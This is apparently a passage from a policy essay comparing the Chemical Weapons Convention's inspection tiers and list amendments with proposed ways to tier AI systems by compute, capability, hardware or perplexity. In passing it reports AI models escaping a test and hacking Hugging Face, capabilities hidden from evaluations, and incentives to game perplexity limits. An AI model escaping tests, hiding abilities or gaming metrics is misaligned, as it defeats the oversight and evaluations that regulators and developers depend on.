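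In March 2026 the Director-General warned that even the plan for 210 inspections might not be feasible, because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions on operations in several countries. The Secretariat already saves on travel by sending teams straight from one inspection to the next, which it did 54 times in 2024. Inspectors are also needed for missions outside the routine programme, which took 820 inspector-days that year, as many as 98 OCPF visits would take.

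Neither side's number determines how well the visits would follow risk. If the OPCW went back to 241 inspections a year with the 2015 split, it would visit 169 OCPFs a year, and the implied interval between visits would fall from 32 years to 26, a small improvement. If the 32 additional visits all went to high-relevance OCPFs, the interval for those sites would fall from about 18 years to 11. That allocation would conflict with the guidelines on geography and the national cap, so members would have to reopen rules that protect some of them from inspection, which is harder than agreeing on a number of visits.

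By the autumn of 2026 it was unclear whether the OPCW could pay for its existing programme. Koblentz reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons (*Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). The Executive Council adopted a decision on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October (Sussex Harvard Information Bank, *OPCW institutional documents*). On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because of unpaid American dues (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

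Dallafior ordered a pause in operational activities during December. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026) reported that the pause was also meant to give the Secretariat time to review its plans for 2027, for which members had approved a return to 241 inspections. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that operations could also stop from 1 January if dues remained unpaid. The shortfall was about €20 million, equal to 60% of what members had budgeted for all verification in 2026.

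## Undeclared activity and out-of-date lists

If the OPCW returns to 241 inspections a year, its inspectors will see more of the plants that governments have declared. They still won't see sites that governments have left out, and governments won't have to declare new poisons that the schedules don't cover. Syria is the best-documented case of the first problem, and the Novichok nerve agents are the best-known case of the second.

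### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the system worked for those locations. Inspectors confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed, and by January 2016 they had confirmed the same for the entire declared stock of more than 1,300 tonnes.

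Syria's declaration never looked complete. Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 "outstanding issues" with it and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. By checking the paperwork, the OPCW could tell that something was missing, but it couldn't establish what or where because the government controlled the territory and the records. In 2017, more than three years after Syria had promised to give up its chemical weapons, its forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

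Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. More than 100 locations that Syria had not declared may have been part of the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That is about four for every declared location. Inspectors began visiting them in March 2025 and had reached more than 20 by late May 2026. At that pace the rest would take nearly five more years, although security threats kept inspectors out of the country for part of the spring.

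At one site, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second round of samples revealed another agent. In August 2025, experts from the old weapons programme told the OPCW that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. The OPCW told its members in March that, according to Syrian officials, the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard. This happened even though the new government was cooperating and the OPCW had advised it to keep the cylinders where they were.

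In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number of munitions at more than 70. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that some were rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

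In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a record of a Security Council briefing. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. In early November, they identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

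The figure of 100 covers places where chemical weapons activity may have happened, and some will probably prove irrelevant. In May the OPCW thought at least four of those it had visited might be sites Syria should have declared. The 42 bombs were empty, and the confirmed finds so far look small beside the 1,300 tonnes Syria gave up. But the full amount may never be known. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't believe a 100% accurate declaration is possible.

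### The inspection that no government has requested

Challenge inspections are meant for cases like this one and can reach undeclared sites. Bertha (2021) explains in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the accusing state must give evidence of a possible violation but needn't have suffered harm itself. The Executive Council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope.

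No member used this right against Syria before or after Khan Shaykhun. The United States also did not use it against Iran in the treaty's first five years, despite repeatedly accusing Iran of violations, which Iran denied.

One likely reason is that the accuser risks a lot on a single visit. Its evidence may reveal how its intelligence service works. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' warning and can keep the team out of the disputed site for up to 108 hours after the team lands, although inspectors may monitor the exits in the meantime. If the team finds nothing, the accused can say that the OPCW has cleared it, even if the weapons were at another site nearby.

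Bertha adds that the problem gets worse with time. The first challenge inspection would attract enormous political and press attention, and expectations rise with every year that passes without one. An inconclusive result could discredit the procedure, so governments have a reason to wait for a perfect case. But in such a case, such as an obvious attack on civilians, they may feel they already know enough to act without an inspection.

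A week after the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian targets. Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. A request would have been far less dangerous than air strikes, and it would have shown whether the procedure works. But it was a poor fit for Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and finding it in a Syrian warehouse would have proved little. The better time to ask was probably a year earlier, when inspectors could have looked for the source of the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun.

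A government that wants to raise a concern less dramatically can ask the Executive Council to clarify the matter. If that doesn't resolve the concern within 60 days, the government can request a special session of all the members, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Article 09*. These steps carry less risk for the accuser, but neither gives inspectors access to a site.

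### What governments used instead

In place of challenge inspections, members and the United Nations created missions for particular questions, mostly about Syria.

| Mission | Question it addresses | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | Is Syria's declaration complete? | The OPCW set it up in 2014; a new Office of Special Missions took over the work in June 2025 |
| Fact-Finding Mission | Did someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon in Syria? | The OPCW set it up in 2014, and the Executive Council endorsed its work in 2015 |
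| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | Who carried out the attack? | The Security Council created it in 2015; its mandate ended in 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Who carried out the attacks that the joint body had not reported on? | Members voted for it in June 2018 |
| Technical assistance visits | What do the samples contain? | A government asks for help on its own territory, as Ukraine has done |

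These missions had an advantage over challenge inspections because no government had to risk inspectors failing to find a hidden weapon within a few days, so investigators could spend years gathering evidence from many sources. They established that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks, which inspecting a warehouse might never have shown.

They were much less useful for finding what Syria had hidden. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights in the organisation, but this didn't open the sites either. The Council restored the rights in July 2026, after a new government had started opening the sites voluntarily.

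The Secretariat also needs a request before it can start a special mission. After reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told members in March 2026 that the Secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative" and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. The Secretariat's standing mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria, so members would have to decide case by case whether to extend it to another country.

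### How members can change the lists

Article XV has one procedure for amending the Convention and a simpler one for changing its annexes. An amendment to the main treaty needs a special conference, where a single negative vote defeats it, and then ratification by every country that voted in favour. The schedules are in an annex, and they would probably never change if they had to go through the full amendment procedure.

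The simpler procedure covers every change to the list of chemicals, as well as administrative and technical changes to most of the other annexes. It works like this:

1. Any member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences and inform the other members.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved without a vote.
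4. If someone objects, the annual conference of all members decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
5. The change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, unless members set another period. No parliament has to ratify it.

If no member objects, a change such as adding a chemical should take about a year, half of which is the notice period. The drafters deliberately excluded some rules from this procedure, including Part X of the Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections, so fixing the unused challenge procedure would require a full treaty amendment.

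### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Seven months later the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. Russia then made its own proposal, the final version of which covered another Novichok-type agent and a group of nerve agents called carbamates.

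The members adopted both proposals at their conference in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Governments took about seven of those months to make a proposal and 13 to agree on it, and most of the rest was the notice period. Bertha writes that this remains the only time members have changed the schedules, and credits the Salisbury attack with creating the political will.

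The procedure was therefore only a small part of the delay. A Russian chemist had publicly described the Novichok programme in 1992, so governments knew of these agents before the Convention took effect. They could have used Article XV at any time in the following 21 years.

The general-purpose criterion already made the Salisbury attack illegal, but listing Novichoks in Schedule 1 brought them under stricter peacetime rules. They now count towards the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, members may not trade them with non-members, and laboratories that make more than tiny amounts must declare it. The listing also widened thousands of other inspections, because inspectors in every industry tier look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which have included Novichoks since June 2020. But inspectors rarely take samples, so the wider search may have made little practical difference.

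The new duties fell mainly on honest holders of the chemicals, such as defence laboratories that test masks and antidotes. A government with a secret assassination programme had no reason to declare it in 2018 and still had none in 2020.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW reported that the agent was similar in structure to the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules. The list omitted this closely related agent even though it covered whole families of chemicals and was written with this class of weapon in mind.

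### New ways to make and design chemicals

Navalny survived, but he died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the cause was epibatidine. Russia disputes this. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South and Central American frog, and laboratories have been able to make it since the 1990s. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, yet it is on none of the schedules. The Director-General replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill someone counts as a chemical weapon under the Convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

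The ban covers biological production, but the tiers may not. The OCPF rules apply to plants that make organic chemicals "by synthesis", a term the Convention doesn't define. It plainly covers a conventional reactor, but it's debatable whether it covers a tank of engineered yeast that makes the same chemical, so two factories with identical products could face different duties.

Tonnage becomes a worse measure of a plant's capability as equipment shrinks. Bertha describes OCPFs as usually small, multipurpose sites where automated equipment can switch between products, which also makes them easier to convert to weapons production. She wants more inspections of them as they spread around the world. But a workshop that makes 40 different products, half a tonne of each, could be highly adaptable and still stay below the OCPF thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes.

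Computer-aided chemical design affects the lists more directly. In December 2024 the OPCW's Director-General set up a working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board. The group's March 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the Convention. Software that predicts a molecule's properties could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that the schedules don't explicitly cover, but it could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a harmful chemical.

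The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. These laboratories rely less on skilled staff, so their spread could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme. The group recommended that the OPCW monitor these developments continuously, because any single study would soon be out of date. It also recommended that the OPCW develop indicators of AI misuse to share with members.

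The group was more optimistic about verification. It suggested using AI to digitise declarations, extract the data and look for inconsistencies, with people still making the judgements. That could help with the hundreds of mismatched trade reports the OPCW receives each year. AI could also analyse satellite images and other public information to prepare inspectors for a mission. Most of this would help the OPCW make better use of the information it already gets. Satellite images are an exception because they can show a building that a government hasn't mentioned, though not what is inside it.

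Software can suggest new candidates for chemical weapons far faster than 193 governments can discuss them, and no realistic improvement to Article XV would close that gap. The threat is easy to overstate, though. A computer-designed chemical becomes a weapon only if someone can make, store and deliver it, and as Italy pointed out in the 1980s, many very toxic substances would make poor weapons.

### Do tiers need both repairs?

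The cases of Syria and the Novichoks suggest that any tiered system, including one for AI, needs a way to reach undeclared activity and a way to update its lists quickly. Tiers divide attention among the things people have declared, but the worst violations are likely to be undeclared.

Tiers mostly direct attention to declared things, but inconsistencies in a declaration can also reveal that something has been left out. The OPCW knew for a decade that Syria was hiding something because Syria's account of its programme was inconsistent. A detailed declaration is harder to fake than a short one, since more figures have to agree with each other. This is a reason to ask for detailed declarations in the most dangerous tier, even if inspectors rarely visit.

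Government programmes provide good support for the claim that the worst violations are undeclared. Libya is a second example. It joined the Convention in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities declared a hidden stock of mustard gas munitions. In both countries, the full extent of the programme started to become known only after the government had collapsed. It is hard to say how common such stocks are, because a government still in power can keep hiding them.

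The case for inspecting undeclared sites is strong, but the Convention shows that a legal right to do so isn't enough. Its members have had one of the most far-reaching inspection rights in arms control for 29 years and have never used it. The right may have deterred someone, but it clearly didn't deter Syria, and it might not have worked there even if used. The accusing country would have had to pick the right place out of more than 100, and the cylinders near Aleppo disappeared even under a friendly government.

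The design of challenge inspections probably contributed to their non-use. Only a government can request one, the request is a public accusation, and there is no routine version that would make the first one less conspicuous. AI rules could let the inspectorate's own staff request access to a suspicious data centre, or require a few visits to undeclared sites every year so that a visit implied no accusation. These powers would be less dramatic than challenge inspections, but inspectors might use them. However, governments would give up control over who gets accused, which the Convention's negotiators were not willing to do in 1992.

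How quickly a list needs to be amended depends on what the list does. The Convention's lists were out of date for decades, but it is hard to show that this caused much harm, because the ban applied to Novichoks all along and their makers would not have declared them anyway. Quick amendment also has drawbacks. Companies need time to learn new rules, and a body that can add to a list overnight can also add the wrong things.

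An AI rule without a general ban behind it would be weaker. If a developer's duties depend only on whether a model is on a list or above a threshold, a model that falls outside is legal until someone changes the rule. The EU had this problem with sexual deepfakes, which its AI Act didn't expressly prohibit until an amendment took effect in December 2026. The Convention's schedules took 27 months to catch up with Novichoks, but using them as weapons was illegal throughout because the Convention's ban never depended on the schedules.

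## What could place an AI system in a tier

The Convention's schedules list chemicals, and a laboratory can usually tell whether a sample contains one. AI has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can yet tell what a model can do by examining its weights. Regulators have to sort AI systems by something else, and the main candidates are training compute, measured capability, the computing hardware an organisation holds, and intended use.

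### Compute, capability, hardware and use

The table judges each candidate by four tests that a chemical on a schedule passes fairly well.

| Candidate | What it measures | Known before harm? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it track danger? | How easily can a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Yes, before training starts | Partly, from chip and power records | Loosely, and less well each year | Moderately, by disguising or undercounting parts of the training |
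| Measured capability | Results of tests on a model | Only once some version of the model exists | Only with access to the model | Most closely | Fairly easily, by testing badly or hiding abilities |
| Hardware held | Number and speed of the chips one organisation controls | Yes, before training starts | Yes, more easily than the others | Very loosely | Moderately, by renting chips or spreading them among companies |
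| Intended use | The purpose that a developer or user states | Yes, but the use can change later | Only by following what users do | Well for narrow systems, badly for general ones | Very easily, by describing the system differently |

Capability is the criterion closest to what regulators care about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Testers then measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate. Some developers also specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A rule could list such capabilities the way the Convention's schedules list chemicals.

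In any law with capability tiers, the tiers can be no more accurate than the tests used to assign them. A good result shows that a model can do something, but a poor one may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way or that the developer trained the model to hide the ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play.

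Outsiders also depend on the developer's cooperation. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The OPCW also withholds one company's production figures from others, but its inspectors apply agreed rules on what counts as a discrepancy. No comparable standard exists for deciding how much a model speeds up research, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

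Hardware is the easiest of the four to see because chips are physical objects that companies make, sell and install. But a cluster's size shows only what its owner could train, much as a chemical plant's size shows what it could make. Counting the chips a company owns can also mislead, because the company can train a large model entirely on rented ones. A hardware rule would have to cover the cloud companies that rent them out.

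The EU AI Act already sorts many AI systems by intended use. Article 5 bans some practices, and a "high-risk" class covers uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams and controlling parts of the electricity supply. This approach works for a program sold for one purpose, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which may screen applicants and write software with the same weights.

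A chemical's place in the Convention's schedules depends partly on its peaceful use across the whole market. An individual holder's purpose matters only under the general ban. A tier for AI models could likewise depend on what a kind of model is generally used for, and a separate rule could cover the purposes of particular users.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Legislators have mostly used compute to place AI systems in tiers. The main thresholds are far apart, partly because their drafters wanted different things to happen when a developer crosses them.

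| Rule | Status | Line | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, adopted in 2024 | 10^25 operations; Commission guidelines use 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all | Above 10^25, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights |
| California's SB 53 | Law, signed in 2025 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer must publish information about safety and report certain incidents |
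| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; also clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | The company had to report to the federal government |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Proposal, published in 2025 | 10^22 and 10^24 operations; also clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Monitoring above 10^22 and a ban above 10^24; larger clusters must go into monitored sites |

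The American order, which is no longer in force, came closest to the structure of the Convention's lightest tier. It set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, much as the Convention sets a lower tonnage threshold for OCPFs whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Both approaches combine a crude measure of quantity with an easily checked sign of what the product could be used for.

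The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which is the legal test in Article 51. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company above the line must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that its model exceptionally doesn't pose a systemic risk. A chemical company can't make a similar argument, because a plant that makes 300 tonnes of a relevant unlisted chemical is an OCPF however harmless its product is.

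The Commission can also place a model below the line in the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are the nearest thing in AI law to the Convention's guidelines for its schedules:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
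- the amount of training compute, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
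- the number of registered end users

Like the schedule guidelines, Annex XIII doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries or how many a model must meet. That leaves room for argument, but it also lets officials act on a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The Commission can designate a single model by its own decision, whereas the Convention's members needed a proposal from a government and the agreement of a conference to list Novichoks.

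California has no such override. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. From the start of 2027, a state agency must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but changing them requires new legislation. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

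A well-placed threshold doesn't help much if the duties attached to it don't cover the harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

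The draft treaty sets much lower thresholds because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who stays below the hardware threshold would therefore need a long time to reach the banned level of training in secret, at least with 2025 methods.

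### How a fixed line decays

Those methods keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They first combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then modelled the score as

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data, and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

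The estimate is rough because the three families give very different values of k, and the annual factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The table shows how each would change the number of operations needed for a model that starts at 10^26.

| Time passed | No improvement | Sixfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
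| 2 years | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^20 |

On the central estimate, a capability that today requires a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall below the EU's line in about 15 months, and below the draft treaty's ban in a little over two and a half years. To keep the line at the same level of capability, a regulator would have to halve it about every five months. The Convention's simplified procedure takes about a year when nobody objects, and in that time a compute line would become six times too high. Over 27 months, the time between the Salisbury attack and the listing of Novichoks, it would become more than 50 times too high.

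This decay already seems to have affected California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post that cites a clarification on social media. SB 53 counts those stages too, so the models below 10^26 aren't frontier models under the law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its publication duties concern its frontier models. If lawmakers chose 10^26 to catch the most advanced systems, it presumably misses more of them than they expected.

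The disclosure also showed how hard it is to judge compute from outside. In a reply to the same post, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for one generation of Anthropic's Opus models, and worked through what the models must have looked like if the true figure was about a quarter of that. Part of the uncertainty was over the unit, a problem that doesn't arise when phosgene is measured in tonnes. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit operations are faster and less precise, so two training runs with the same total number of operations may have used quite different amounts of computing.

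A law could keep a threshold from going out of date by including a formula that lowers it every year, but the formula would rely on an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. If the threshold fell sixfold a year while algorithms stood still, after two years it would be 36 times too low and would catch many developers whose models were no more capable than before. If algorithms instead improved fiftyfold a year, it would be about 70 times too high after the same period. Regular review by officials seems safer, provided that they can change the number themselves. The European Commission has this power under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use it.

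The draft treaty goes further and restricts some AI research, including work that would make training more efficient. This is logical, because a ban on training above 10^24 operations can't stay effective for long if anyone may publish a method that needs a tenth as many. But it demands far more than the Convention, which restricts what chemists may make as weapons but leaves them free to find more efficient reactions.

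Sarin is as toxic now as it was in 1992, but AI models keep changing, and it isn't obvious whether a threshold for them should rise or fall. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make a weapon, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. But the EU's test compares a model with the most advanced ones, whatever those can do. If developers use more compute for their best models every year, that test could justify raising the threshold, because a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is. Lowering the threshold keeps adding developers, including small ones, while raising it releases models that are as capable as they ever were. Regulators probably need both tests, since an older model remains dangerous after a newer one overtakes it, and nobody has yet tested the newest models in the real world.

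### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a different measure, which would automatically account for better algorithms. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

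On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

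Perplexity is an attractive alternative to compute because it measures a result. A company that finds an algorithm six times as efficient can build a better model while staying under a compute limit, but that model would have lower perplexity and so reach a perplexity limit sooner. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, but doubted it was exactly the right metric.

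Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The figures below come from his post, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The last column comes from the scale that Ho and colleagues built a year earlier.

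| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score used by Anthropic | Score from Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 | 2.51 |

A limit on pretraining loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Both capability scales rank the four models in the same order, so o3's higher ranking doesn't look like a quirk of Anthropic's scoring. In the Convention's terms, loss measures the quality of a precursor, which is useful to know, but the finished product depends on what the maker does with it.

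Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the number by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to a letter that appears there. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones exist, and some would be hard to tell apart from honest changes in method. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out any abilities its developer had hidden.

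The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

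Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and any common limit would affect the two companies differently, so neither is a neutral judge of the measure. But Pachocki had raised some of the same problems himself. According to Larsen and colleagues, his post acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, isn't tied to evaluations that anyone can act on, misses progress outside pretraining, and may have a minimum that nobody can determine. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared set of test documents. They are more worried about better algorithms that companies discover but don't use. These would accumulate while a limit held, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the algorithms, could then advance very quickly. They still favour the proposal because they think a delay would be valuable and a first standard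 can be improved.

Perplexity tracks capability better than compute does, but it can't be measured until pretraining is under way. Measuring it also requires an auditor with access to the model, whereas a compute limit could be checked using records of chips and electricity. Perplexity looks more useful as one of several measurements for a higher tier than as the threshold for deciding who must declare.

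### Compute as a first filter

The best case for compute is as a first filter, which has to be easy to apply, available early, and light on everyone who is plainly not a concern. Compute meets all three requirements. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. A university laboratory can tell without legal advice that it is below that threshold. Some harmless models will be above it, but if the first duty is only to declare the model and test it, the mistake places a relatively small burden on the developer.

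The Convention's negotiators gave up on defining "production capacity" and settled for tonnes of product. Producing 200 tonnes of paint ingredients is not considered dangerous. The tonnage shows only that a site is big enough to be worth knowing about. Compute serves the same purpose for AI. Critics complain that it doesn't measure danger, but neither does the threshold for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). On this view, a dangerous capability is the AI counterpart of a listed chemical, and compute is the counterpart of tonnage.

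Compute is a risky first filter because it can miss capable systems, which then never reach the better tests behind it. Catching too many systems is less serious, since those tests can sort them out. Compute also misses more over time, as the amount needed for a given capability falls. On the central estimate, a capability that needed 28 million chip-hours would need fewer than 800,000 two years later, at a cost of about $1.5 million. Developers can also get capability from sources that a count of the final training run may omit, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because this extra compute could distort the relationship they wanted to measure.

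Missed models matter more for a treaty than for a domestic law. BackslashN's post considered Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement under which countries could share better algorithms openly because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If models near the frontier need less than 10^26 operations, an unwatched cluster may soon be big enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the really dangerous capabilities need. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10^26. These are guesses about unpublished figures, but the reply identifies the quantity that matters for a treaty, which is the least compute needed to reach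 a dangerous capability. The compute used for most new models is a poor guide to it.

Despite this objection, compute can still be the first criterion, though not the only one. A threshold around 10^25 operations, with a power like the one in Annex XIII to add models trained with less compute, would miss fewer models than California's does. A register of large chip clusters would add a second criterion, because a developer whose final training run looks small may still own or rent far more hardware than that run needed. Both thresholds would need frequent revision, and the stricter tiers would have to depend on capability, even though capability tests are still poor.

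### Dangerous and valuable at once

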